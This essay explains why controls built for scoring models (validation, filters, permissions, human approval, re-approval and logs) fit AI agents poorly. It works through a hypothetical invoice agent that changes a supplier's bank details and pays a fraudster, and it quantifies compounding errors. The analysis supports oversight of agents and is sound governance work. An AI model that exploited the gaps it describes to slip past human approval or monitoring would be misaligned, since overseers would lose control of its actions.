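# Why controls built for input-output systems fail for AI agents

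## What separates an AI agent from a system that turns an input into an output?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by using software tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. Companies now use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork. Most rules and internal checks for automated systems predate this use. Regulators and firms wrote them for simpler software, such as a credit-scoring model, which takes in an applicant's details, returns a number and leaves the next step to a person or a fixed program. Whether these controls still work when the software takes successive steps itself depends on how the two kinds of system differ.

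### A function and a policy

An input-output system maps each input to an output and takes no further action itself. It is a function, *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* might be the fields of a loan application and *y* the estimated chance of default. The output depends only on *x*, so one applicant's file has no effect on the next applicant's score. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) calls the main family of such systems classical machine learning. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until it reliably reproduces the known outcomes of past cases. The model then scores new cases. Fraud scoring and credit underwriting are standard uses.

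An agent takes a little more notation. Let *g* be the goal, *o* an observation (an email, a search result, an error message) and *a* an action. By step *t* the agent has a history:

*h*ₜ = (*g*, *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ)

A policy, π, maps that whole history to the next action, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ). The environment (everything outside the agent, including databases, banks and the people who answer emails) then produces a new observation, *o*ₜ₊₁. The history grows by one action and one observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops.

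A tool call is a single action that an agent takes through software, such as sending an email, editing a record or making a payment. Feedback is what the environment returns after an action, which the agent uses to choose the next one. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one task. In a closed loop, a system's outputs change the inputs it later receives.

Security researchers Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, quote a shorter definition from the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." They compare this loop to the one US Air Force Colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots, who repeatedly observe, orient themselves, decide and act as the situation changes.

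The language model inside most current agents is itself an input-output system. It takes in text, returns text, and starts fresh each time. An ordinary program around the model runs it in a loop. The program reads a tool call in the model's output, carries out the call, appends the result to the text so far, and sends all of that text, called the context, back to the model. So a firm can put a loop around a model it has approved as an input-output system and get a system that behaves quite differently.

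### One invoice, two systems

Suppose a company buys cardboard boxes from a supplier. An email arrives with an invoice for £18,400 and a note that the supplier has changed banks.

In the older input-output arrangement, a fraud model scores each supplier invoice from 0 to 1 based on the amount, the sender's address, the time since the last invoice and whether the bank account matches the one on file. One invoice scores 0.82, mostly because the account is new. Under company policy, any invoice that scores above 0.7 goes to a clerk, who telephones the supplier. The model does nothing after producing the score, and it would produce 0.82 again tomorrow from the same fields.

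Now give the job to an agent, with the instruction to deal with supplier invoices as they come in. Its trajectory might run like this:

| Step | Tool call | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the email | An invoice for £18,400, an order number and new bank details |
| 2 | Look up the order | The order exists, the boxes arrived and the amount matches |
| 3 | Edit the supplier's record to show the new bank details | The system confirms the change |
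| 4 | Pay £18,400 to the account on the supplier's record | The bank confirms the payment |
| 5 | Reply to the supplier with the payment date | Possibly another email |

Steps 1 and 2 only read information. The other three change something outside the agent, and a later call cannot always reverse those changes. The company can correct a record, for example, but it may not get the money back. Nobody wrote this sequence down in advance. If the lookup had shown that the company had already paid for the order, a sensible agent would have skipped steps 3 and 4 and written back to query the invoice.

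### Chaining and adaptation

Two separate properties are at work in that table, and discussions of agents often run them together.

Chaining means that the result of one action feeds the next. The agent looks up the order whose number appears in the email, and at step 4 it sends the money to the account it wrote into the record at step 3. Chaining doesn't require intelligence, since a twenty-line script that copies an order number from one system to another and triggers a payment does it too, following the same path every time.

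Adaptation means that the system's behaviour changes in response to feedback. It can happen in three ways, which a slightly longer formula keeps apart:

*a*ₜ = π_θ(*M*, *h*ₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training set, and *M* for any notes that the agent keeps between tasks.

Within a task, only the history *h*ₜ changes. Once the agent reads that the company has already paid for the order, it responds to the same email with a query instead of a payment. The response has changed but the policy has not, because the policy maps whole histories to actions.

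*M* changes across tasks. After paying, the agent might store a note that this supplier has moved banks and that the new account is fine. Next month it reads the note and goes straight to payment. If the note is wrong, the error persists until the note is corrected or removed.

In retraining, the developer, or a process the developer set up, uses records of past tasks to adjust the parameters θ, which produces a different model.

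Only retraining changes an agent's parameters. The agent can also adapt through its context and stored notes while its parameters stay the same as when the firm approved it, so a firm that watches for new model versions will miss these changes. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, use the mathematics of control engineering to make the same distinction, with one equation for how memory changes and another for how parameters change. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay on an online forum, explains in plainer terms that a language model can look open-loop because its parameters are fixed, yet be closed-loop because its memory and context influence what it does.

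A commenter on that essay objected that feeding a model's output back to it does not close a loop in the engineering sense, because the system must also receive some evaluation of how well the output served an objective. The objection is fair for a chatbot that only rereads its earlier sentences. It applies less to the invoice agent, because much of what its tools return is such an evaluation, or close to one. When the bank reports that the account name does not match, the agent can learn that the payment failed and roughly why. The broader definition of a closed loop used here requires only that outputs change later inputs.

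### A matter of degree

Many systems fall between the fraud model and the invoice agent. A lot of products sold as agents follow a fixed workflow. In one such workflow, ordinary code fetches an email, a language model extracts the order number, code looks up the order, and the model drafts a reply for a clerk to send. The model chooses the wording but has no say in which steps to take. Such a system chains steps together but adapts very little, so it is close to the input-output end of the range.

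Eslami and Yu rank systems on a five-level scale by what they can change while running. At level 1, a system executes a fixed policy. At level 2, it also has memory and can adjust its own parameters, and at level 3 it can choose among tools and strategies that the designer has supplied. At level 4, it can rearrange the workflow itself, and at level 5 it can revise its goals. The invoice agent belongs at about level 3, or at level 4 if it can add its own steps. Eslami and Yu also separate autonomy from agency. A program that pays every matching invoice overnight, unattended, has full autonomy in their sense but no agency, because its rule never varies. They write about AI in physical control systems such as vehicles and robots, and although their stability conditions do not apply to accounts departments, the scale can still serve there as a rough guide.

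The fraud model isn't entirely free of feedback either. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* concedes that no real system is open-loop, since nobody can guarantee that its outputs will never affect its inputs. Thieves whose invoices are rejected will write the next batch differently. But that loop runs through other people and takes weeks or months, while the agent goes through its loop several times while processing a single invoice.

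There is also a formal argument that the distinction is no distinction at all. A policy is already a function, with the history as its input. Put the agent and its environment together and the result is one very large mapping, from the goal and the starting state of the world to a probability for every possible trajectory τ:

P(τ) = P(*o*₁) × π(*a*₁ | *h*₁) × *E*(*o*₂ | *h*₁, *a*₁) × π(*a*₂ | *h*₂) × …

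Each π is the probability that the agent takes a given action after a given history, and each *E* is the probability that the environment responds in a given way. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't necessarily follow that a tester can treat the agent as a big input-output system and test it like any other.

The number of possible cases is one obstacle to testing an agent, though probably the lesser one. If the environment can respond to each action in ten distinguishable ways, twenty responses in a row allow 10²⁰ histories, which would take about three thousand years to run at a billion per second. But testers don't run every possible input through a fraud model either. They take a sample, say ten thousand old invoices, and assume that next month's will look much the same. That assumption is reasonable because the invoices come from suppliers, and the score on one invoice has little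 effect on what the next one contains.

An agent's actions partly determine its histories. A new model will edit different records, ask different questions and receive replies that aren't in any existing file, so the old model's trajectories don't represent the ones the new model will produce. The *E* terms are harder still to test. A tester can run the policy π as often as the budget allows, but the environment *E* includes the bank's systems, the supplier's staff and anyone trying to defraud the company, which the tester can at best simulate. Although π and *E* together define one large mapping, the tester has direct access only to π.

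### How far financial firms already use agents

Finance is a useful place to look because its firms answer surveys and its regulators have started to ask specifically about agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026 and reported that 52% had "active" adoption of agentic AI. That figure combines the 29% that were still piloting agents with the 23% that had moved past pilots. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than traditional institutions (45%), but nearly all of the gap was in pilots. Beyond that stage, the shares were 25% and 23%.

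Participation was voluntary, the firms described themselves, and more than a third had fewer than 50 employees. The Cambridge report's definition is also slightly inconsistent. The main text describes a system that observes intermediate results and revises its approach, which is an agent in the sense used here. The glossary's definition requires only a multi-step system that can run complex workflows without continuous human intervention, which might include a long fixed workflow.

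Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) surveyed 20 large firms with 78 affiliated licensed companies in July and August 2026. According to The Standard (2026), 30% already used agentic AI in their operations and 25% were piloting it. The combined 55% only weakly supports the Cambridge number, because the SFC asked only large firms and the Cambridge sample leans towards small ones. The round numbers suggest that the percentages refer to the 20 firms, in which case 30% is six firms and a single firm moves the result by five points. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026) lists uses ranging from information retrieval and drafting to software development, operational workflows and some trading-related activities, with differing degrees of autonomy and human involvement.

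The Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research surveyed the same city between January and July 2026 and found a much lower figure. Zhou (2026), in *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*, reported that 13% of financial institutions had implemented agentic AI and 56% planned to. With only those two categories, it is hard to tell where a firm running a pilot would be counted.

The highest figure comes from a 2026 survey by two UK financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, to which 196 firms responded. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 80% of them said they were already deploying AI agents. Most of those agents recommend an action, and a person decides whether to take it and carries it out. Only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. The Financial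 Stability Board, a global standard setter, describes agents more narrowly, as systems capable of planning, reasoning and executing tasks "with limited human oversight", according to Reuters (2026). Many of the firms in the 80% presumably have no agents that fit that description.

These results range from 13% to 80% in surveys taken within about a year, probably more because the surveys counted different things than because the firms differed. More relevant to the invoice example, Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of the UK firms expected agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers, even with planned deployments included. It is already possible to build an agent that edits a supplier's record and then pays the supplier, but most of these firms do not yet intend to let one do it.

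## What do conventional controls take for granted?

A company that deploys the invoice fraud model would normally apply seven controls. Its staff validate the model before use and filter its inputs and outputs. They limit what the model and the people who work with it can access or spend, and they split risky duties between employees. A clerk approves doubtful payments, the company re-approves the model after any change, and staff keep a log they can use to explain each score. All seven controls work well on the fraud model. Each relies on an assumption about the system that people rarely state, because it is nearly always true of input-output systems.

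### SR 11-7 and its definition of a model

US bank supervisors came close to writing these facts down. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sent its examiners a letter titled *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The letter accompanied a longer text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve wrote with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The longer text covered model risk management, the practices by which banks test, approve, monitor and document quantitative models. The agencies replaced it in April 2026.

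The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies theories and assumptions "to process input data into quantitative estimates". The inputs may include expert judgment, as long as the output is a quantity. Such a model has an input component, a processing component that produces the estimates, and a reporting component that turns them into useful business information. The fraud model easily fits this definition, since its inputs are the invoice fields, its processing component produces the score of 0.82, and its reporting component is the screen on which the clerk reads the score.

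In the same text, model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs. Its two main causes are errors in the model and the use of a sound model for the wrong job. Either way, the output causes harm only through a decision based on it. A score of 0.82, for example, does the company no harm until a clerk, or a payment program with a fixed rule, acts on it.

The invoice agent doesn't fit this definition well. When it pays a supplier £18,400, that figure isn't an estimate, and nobody has to read a report before the payment goes through. The agencies did add in a footnote that more qualitative approaches should also have a rigorous control process, even though they fell outside the definition. A bank running an agent in 2025 therefore had a reason to control it but little guidance on how to do so.

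### Validation before use

Validation means testing, usually before use, that a system performs as intended within known limits. Say the company has 10,000 old invoices and knows which were fraudulent. Validators run the model on them, count the frauds that score below 0.7 and the genuine invoices that score above it, and compare both counts with the error the company will accept. Under SR 11-7, validators should generally be people who did not build the model, do not use it, and have no stake in the result.

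The guidance divided validation into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the design. A validator asks why a new bank account should raise the score, whether the old invoices are reasonably representative of the company's suppliers, and how far the score moves when one input changes a little. If an extra £100 on the invoice takes the score from 0.82 to 0.30, the model is unstable.
- Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate and compare the scores with another model's. They also study overrides, the cases where a user ignores or reverses the output. If clerks keep clearing the invoices that the model flags, it probably needs rebuilding.
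- Outcomes analysis compares the outputs with what happened. In back-testing, one form of it, the company takes a period that played no part in building the model, such as last March, and checks which invoices turned out to be fraudulent.

Behind all this is a quantity that the validators are trying to estimate, the expected loss per invoice:

Expected loss = Σ P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) × *L*(*x*, *y*)

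The sum runs over every kind of invoice *x* and every score *y*. P(*x*) is how often that kind of invoice arrives, P(*y* | *x*) is the chance that the model gives it that score, and *L*(*x*, *y*) is what that score costs the company. The old invoices give a good estimate of next month's loss if these three terms stay roughly the same.

Most of the hidden assumptions follow from this formula. P(*x*) stays the same only if new inputs resemble the tested ones. P(*y* | *x*) stays the same only if the mapping from input to output remains stable until someone changes it. Adding up losses this way makes sense only if each error belongs to one decision. That condition is easier to meet when an output does nothing by itself, because the loss from one score can't spread into the next invoice.

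*L* also depends on what the model is for. If the company uses scores to choose which suppliers to ring, giving 0.82 to a genuine invoice leads to an unnecessary phone call. If someone starts using the same scores to blacklist firms, the company might lose a supplier. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore wanted development to begin with a clear statement of purpose, and banks to check any later extension of a model beyond its original scope. The EU AI Act also assumes that purpose can be stated in advance, since it regulates a system by its intended purpose. Osmond and Jego (2026) object to this assumption in *Mind the Gap* because an agent generates steps that its developer did not foresee.

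Outcomes analysis can also miss flaws in how an agent reaches a decision. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, argues that existing methods focus mainly on predictive accuracy and so reveal little about the quality of the decision process. This hardly matters for the fraud model, because it produces only a score. But if an agent pays a genuine supplier without looking up the order, a comparison of outcomes would count the payment as a success even though the agent was just lucky. Dixon proposes testing each stage of the decision process separately. He demonstrates this on a portfolio-management agent by testing what it infers about the state of the market, what it forecasts from that, and which investments it then chooses.

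### Filters

Before an invoice reaches the fraud model, ordinary code rejects files with no amount or an unknown currency. After the model scores the invoice, code checks that the score lies between 0 and 1 and applies the 0.7 rule. These are per-step checks, which judge one input, output or action without regard to what came before.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the same method to newer systems. COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a framework for companies' internal controls. One example in the paper is an agent that reconciles accounts. It may post an entry automatically only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes into a queue for a person, with enough context for a proper review.

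A filter of this kind catches only errors that show in the single item it examines. The fraud model's errors can only be there, but an agent's can also be in earlier steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the output of an early step becomes part of the context for later ones, so what a step means for governance depends on what happened before it. For example, paying the account on the supplier's record is what the company wants only if someone trustworthy put the account there, and a filter that sees only the payment can't check that.

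### Permissions and limits

The fraud model needs to read a few fields and write one number. Since the company knows what the model is for, it can grant only that access, so even a badly broken model can't move money.

Transaction limits apply further along, to the staff and programs that act on the score. A clerk might have authority to release payments of up to £20,000. The limit caps the loss on each payment, and the clerk's pace caps the number of payments. At 50 payments a day, the most the company could lose in a day is £1 million. Software that makes 2,000 payments a day under the same limit could lose £40 million. The per-payment limit therefore depended on people working slowly more than it appeared to. Many payment systems also let companies cap the daily total.

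The company can't limit the invoice agent's permissions as tightly. One invoice may require an address change, another a refund, and a third only an email. Because the agent chooses its tools at run time, it needs access to everything an invoice might require, even though most invoices will require only a small part of it.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) criticises model risk management for having no terms to distinguish a system that can only read data from one that can write to a trading system. The criticism is fair to SR 11-7, where a model produces estimates and the question hardly arises. It is less fair to companies as a whole, which have long controlled access through ordinary IT security. COSO leaves those IT controls out of its guidance for the same reason, while noting that they remain necessary. The trouble with agents is therefore partly organisational,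 because the validators who know the model and the administrators who grant its permissions have rarely needed to talk to each other.

### Segregation of duties

Segregation of duties means that no single person or system may carry out two steps that together allow fraud or serious error. In an accounts department, one employee edits suppliers' bank details and another releases payments, since anyone who could do both could pay themselves. COSO also recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its outputs, so the person who sets the fraud model's 0.7 threshold should not also clear flagged invoices.

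Unlike a filter, this control concerns a combination of steps. The company identifies the dangerous pair in advance and assigns roles so that the same person or program never performs both steps, and nobody watches for the combination. The company can do this because the fraud model's output does nothing on its own. A person or fixed program still carries out every step that has consequences, and the company can assign those steps as it likes.

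In the invoice trajectory, the agent edited the bank details at step 3 and released the payment at step 4. Giving the two tools to two agents would formally restore the rule, but if both agents run on the same model and read the same fraudulent email, they may well make the same mistake. The split would then protect the company less than it would between two people.

### Human approval

Suppose 400 invoices arrive each day, the model flags 3% of them, and the clerk spends ten minutes calling the supplier about each flagged invoice. The calls take two hours a day. The control works because the payment waits for the clerk, the clerk has time to call, and the supplier can provide information that the model never had.

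COSO distinguishes two kinds of review. If management approves an entry using only the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI, and COSO expects it to document the prompt, configuration and model version and to keep the same standard of evidence as for any other financial control. If an employee redoes the match for all or a sample of the items, the company is not relying on the AI in that sense, and the evidence can be lighter. The clerk's phone call is closer to this second kind of review.

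Reviewers also have biases. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC warned banks that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on fast payment may be slow to question a low fraud score.

The invoice agent made three outside changes for a single invoice. At 400 invoices a day, that is 1,200 changes, and a clerk who spent one minute on each would need 20 hours a day. The company could ask for approval only at the payment step, but by then the agent has already changed the bank details that the clerk might check the payment against.

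### Re-approval after a change

If the company retrains the fraud model on this year's invoices, P(*y* | *x*) changes and the old test results no longer apply, so someone must validate the model again. SR 11-7 called for validating material changes before they went live. It also called for controls that let only approved people change the model's code and logged every change. It recommended comparing the outputs of the original and adjusted models with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the original.

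COSO would also treat prompts and thresholds as part of the controlled system. In its reconciliation example, several people must approve any change to the posting threshold, and staff then check a sample of results.

Conventional controls assume that somebody causes, or at least notices, every change. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe this assumption as a stable identity, meaning that the model keeps the same parameters and the same kinds of input and output between reviews. They show how agents depart from it using the fields of a bank's model inventory, which records each model's purpose, inputs, outputs and validation status. Editing an agent's instructions can change its purpose. Its inputs include whatever outside services return, and its validation can become outdated overnight when the supplier updates the underlying language model.

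Some of these departures also occur in conventional systems. The fraud model's inputs vary with every invoice, and the inventory records only their type and source. A bank that buys a credit model from a vendor has always faced updates made by someone else. SR 11-7 told banks to expect vendors to monitor and disclose their models' performance, and told banks to do their own monitoring too. The agent's stored notes are a new problem because they change its behaviour without anyone changing the code, instructions or parameters, so nothing prompts a re-approval.

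### Logs with explanations

For the invoice that scored 0.82, the company might store the fields, the model version, the score, the main reason (a new bank account) and the clerk's decision. An auditor can later run the same version on the same fields and check whether the score is still 0.82. The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates and its limits. For generative AI, COSO adds prompts, sources and any confidence scores to the records to keep.

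One record per decision is enough for the fraud model because the score depends only on what is in that record. A record of the agent's step 4 would look fine because it would show the right amount going to the account on file. To understand what went wrong, an investigator would also need the email from step 1, the edit from step 3 and perhaps a note from last month. A company can log those too, but it has to link the entries and keep what each tool returned. Otherwise, an investigator looking for the missing £18,400 will find five entries that each look reasonable and won't be able to see how they led to the loss.

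### The seven controls side by side

| Control | What it assumes | What an agent does to the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before use | New inputs resemble the tested ones, and the purpose is known | Its own actions help to produce its later inputs, and it picks steps that nobody specified |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | An error shows up in a single item, so staff can count errors decision by decision | It takes steps that are harmless or harmful depending on earlier steps |
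| Permissions and transaction limits | The purpose is known, so the company can list the access the system needs | It chooses tools as it goes, so it needs wider access than most tasks use |
| Segregation of duties | An output does nothing until a separate person or fixed program acts on it | It can carry out both halves of a dangerous pair |
| Human approval | The action waits, and a reviewer can keep pace | It acts many times per task, within seconds |
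| Re-approval after a change | The mapping stays stable until someone changes it | It stores notes that alter its later behaviour |
| Logs with explanations | One record contains the reasons for one decision | It spreads the reasons across steps, and sometimes across tasks |

How badly an assumption fails depends on the agent. If a language model only drafts replies for a clerk in a fixed workflow, most of the assumptions in the middle column still hold. Re-approval still mostly works for an agent that keeps no notes between tasks, except when the supplier updates the model.

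### These controls never required determinism

Critics of conventional controls often claim too much. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) write that current model-risk frameworks assume "static, well-specified algorithms and one-time validations", and that one-time validation is inadequate for the non-deterministic behaviour of generative and agentic systems. Osmond and Jego similarly argue that the testing and validation in a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, cannot reliably validate a system that generates non-deterministic, multi-step paths.

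SR 11-7 treated validation as a continuing process. Ongoing monitoring was one of its three parts, and the Federal Reserve told banks to review each model at least once a year. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) says this is necessary because the world drifts away from the data behind the model. Kurshan and colleagues make a stronger case about practice, reporting that many traditional institutions still depend on manual, periodic reviews. An annual review is slow for a system that may rewrite its notes every day, but that is an argument for more frequent monitoring, which the guidance already allowed.

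Calculating expected loss doesn't require a deterministic model, so the objection about randomness also fails. The formula contains a probability, P(*y* | *x*), and a deterministic model is the special case in which one score has probability 1. If a model misjudges 0.5% of invoices at random, a batch of 10,000 should contain about 50 errors, with a standard deviation of about 7. About 95% of batches will have between 36 and 64 errors. The company can budget for that, and if it finds 90 errors, it knows that something has changed.

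Banks have worked this way for decades. A value-at-risk model forecasts the range of a trading desk's profits and losses, and a bank tests it by counting the days on which losses go beyond a stated percentile. At the 99th percentile, the model predicts two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to work out whether gaps between forecasts and outcomes came from flaws in the model or were "purely random and thus consistent with acceptable model performance". SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* that replaced SR 11-7, even excludes deterministic rule-based software from its definition of a model unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it, though it leaves out AI agents too. COSO lists being probabilistic as the first characteristic of generative AI and treats it as a reason to use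 thresholds, sampling and tolerance ranges.

These methods need a stable, measured distribution of outputs. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) states the assumption more accurately than the critics of determinism do: a validated model produces stable, auditable outputs between reviews. Narayanan and Nagaraj likewise describe validation as an attempt to establish a stable distribution of outputs, and point out that one round of tests on an agent covers only the paths it happened to take.

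Errors that share a cause are a good example of the difference. In the batch of 10,000 invoices, give any two decisions a correlation ρ, perhaps because a wrong note in the agent's memory affects both. With *n* decisions and an error rate *p*, the variance in the number of errors becomes:

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 7 to about 71, while the average stays at 50. The company might see hardly any errors for months and then several hundred at once, and a test during the quiet months would make the agent look excellent. Supervisors knew about this problem too and asked banks to check whether value-at-risk failures came in clusters, which works if the test data contain a cluster.

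Making an agent deterministic would therefore fix little. Even if it always took the same action after the same history, it could still read a fraudulent email, change the supplier's bank details and pay the thief, and it would do so every time that email arrived. An agent that acts randomly can also be easy enough to validate, for example if it only chooses between two safe ways of looking up an order.

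## Why does testing before use say less about an agent?

The company that validated its fraud model on old invoices could test the invoice agent in two ways. In a step test, it shows the agent a situation from a clerk's records and compares the agent's next action with what the clerk did. In a whole-task test, it lets the agent handle invoices from start to finish in a simulated accounts department. The company needs to know how whole tasks turn out, and only whole-task tests measure that directly. But they take longer to build and run than step tests, so the company can run fewer of them.

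Regulators already rely on tests before use for some autonomous systems. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for what is effectively a driving test for self-driving vehicles. They add that this kind of regulation is specific to one activity. An examiner would struggle to list the tasks to test for an agent that can take on many kinds of work.

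### Ten trillion sequences

Suppose the invoice agent takes ten steps and can choose any of 20 tools at each one. That makes 20¹⁰ possible sequences of tools, or about ten trillion. Payments also need an amount and an account number, which multiplies the possibilities again. If the company ran 10,000 whole-task tests and no two followed the same sequence of tools, it would have tried about one sequence in a billion.

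This figure makes testing sound harder than it is. Most of those sequences are nonsense, such as paying a supplier ten times without opening an email, and a competent agent will almost never produce them. A tester can also rely on a random sample, as with the fraud model. If an agent completes *n* randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 tasks, that limit is 0.03%, however many sequences are possible.

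The large number matters more for sequences that rarely come up. At 400 invoices a day, a failure rate of 0.03% still allows a failure every eight days or so, possibly through a combination of steps that no tester has watched. The company can estimate how often new combinations will appear. If 3,000 of the 10,000 test tasks followed a sequence that occurred only once, the chance that the next task follows an entirely new sequence is about 30%. (Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.)

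New inputs are less of a problem for the fraud model because similar invoices usually get similar scores. A test on an invoice for £18,400 is good evidence about one for £18,500. But two sequences of agent actions can differ by a single step and end very differently, for example if the agent phones the supplier after paying instead of before.

Real tests of agents often use far fewer than 10,000 tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. It used five tasks and had access to the model for ten business days (METR, 2026). METR called the evaluation preliminary and aimed to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, so the result does not certify the model for handling invoices.

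### Small errors over many steps

Testing individual steps might let the company avoid the cost of testing whole tasks, because it could calculate a task's reliability from the reliability of each step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any single error ruins the task, the chance of completing a task of *T* steps is *p*ᵀ.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of steps, *H*, at which the chance of success falls to *s*:

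*H* ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | about 6,900 |

Passing 100 single-step tests doesn't clearly separate an agent that is 99% reliable per step from one that is 99.9% reliable. The first has a 37% chance of passing them all, and the second has a 90% chance. Yet over a 100-step task, the first would fail almost two times in three and the second only about one time in ten. To be 95% confident that an agent is at least 99.9% reliable per step, the company would need about 3,000 single-step tests without an error.

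Sinha and colleagues found differences of this kind between real models. They asked leading models of 2025 to add up a long list of numbers in one go, and measured the longest list each could handle with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 432. If errors were independent, those lengths would imply roughly one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models would probably look perfect in a test of 100 steps.

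The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that corrects itself. If the invoice agent looks up the wrong order, it may notice that the amount doesn't match and look again, wasting only one step. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attribute models' growing ability to do long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. But the formula can also overestimate an agent's success rate, because it assumes that the agent is just as reliable at step 6 after an error at step 5.

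### Situations the test never covered

The clerks' records contain only situations that clerks got into. A careful clerk phones the supplier before changing its bank details, so the account on file in those records is nearly always right. Once the agent has saved a thief's account number, it is working with a record that no clerk would have produced. It might treat the saved number as proof that the account is genuine. The company can't tell from its step tests whether the agent would do this, because none of them started with a thief's account number on file.

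In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert from records of what the expert did. Developers typically treated such systems as if the systems' actions did not affect the situations they would meet. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this assumption can hurt performance.

Their theorem needs a few definitions. Let *T* be the number of steps and π* the expert's policy. Each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete mistake), and *J* is the expected total cost of a task. Let ε be the probability that the system departs from the expert's action, averaged over the situations that *the expert* encounters. Then, for any policy π:

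*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π*) + *T*²ε

If an error left later situations unchanged, the extra cost would be at most *T*ε. The second *T* comes from the steps after an error. The system has *T* chances to make a first mistake, and each can be followed by up to *T* steps in unfamiliar situations, where ε does not predict its behavior.

For ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, *T*ε is 0.1, or one mistake in every ten tasks, while *T*²ε is 10, or ten mistakes in every task. Doubling the task length to 200 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 and quadruples the second to 40.

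A simple example reaches this bound. Suppose the agent opens the wrong supplier's file at the first step in one task out of ten, and otherwise copies the clerk perfectly. On the clerk's recorded situations, it makes one error per 1,000 steps, so ε is 0.001. But when it opens the wrong file, all 100 steps go wrong, so it averages 0.1 × 100 = 10 mistakes per task. If the first error were equally likely at every step and the agent never recovered, the average would be about 5.

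The theorem doesn't depend on how the system learned. Today's agents aren't trained only by imitation, but the same arithmetic applies whenever the tester measures ε on situations that someone other than the agent produced.

#### When the agent can recover

The squared term overstates the extra cost when mistakes are easy to undo. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a second bound for this case. The extra cost is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a task if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover with a loss of no more than three steps, *u* is 3 and the extra cost in the example is at most 0.3 instead of 10.

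This better result has two conditions. First, ε must now be the error rate in the situations that the system's own actions produce, so the company can't take it from the clerks' records. Second, *u* must be small, which depends on the tools as much as on the agent. A mistaken search wastes one step, but even the best clerk may be unable to get the money back after a mistaken payment, and *u* can then be as large as *T*.

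Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed a training method that deals with the first condition. The system acts, the developers record the situations it gets into, and the expert marks the right action for each. The developers add those examples to the training data and repeat the process. The researchers tried the method on a racing game, on *Super Mario Bros.* and on handwriting recognition. A tester could similarly let the agent run and have a clerk judge every action it takes. This is much more expensive than replaying old records, and the company would have to repeat it for each new version.

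### Do errors lead to more errors?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes make later mistakes more likely. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out a known procedure.

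In this experiment, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than a tester would expect from the first turn.

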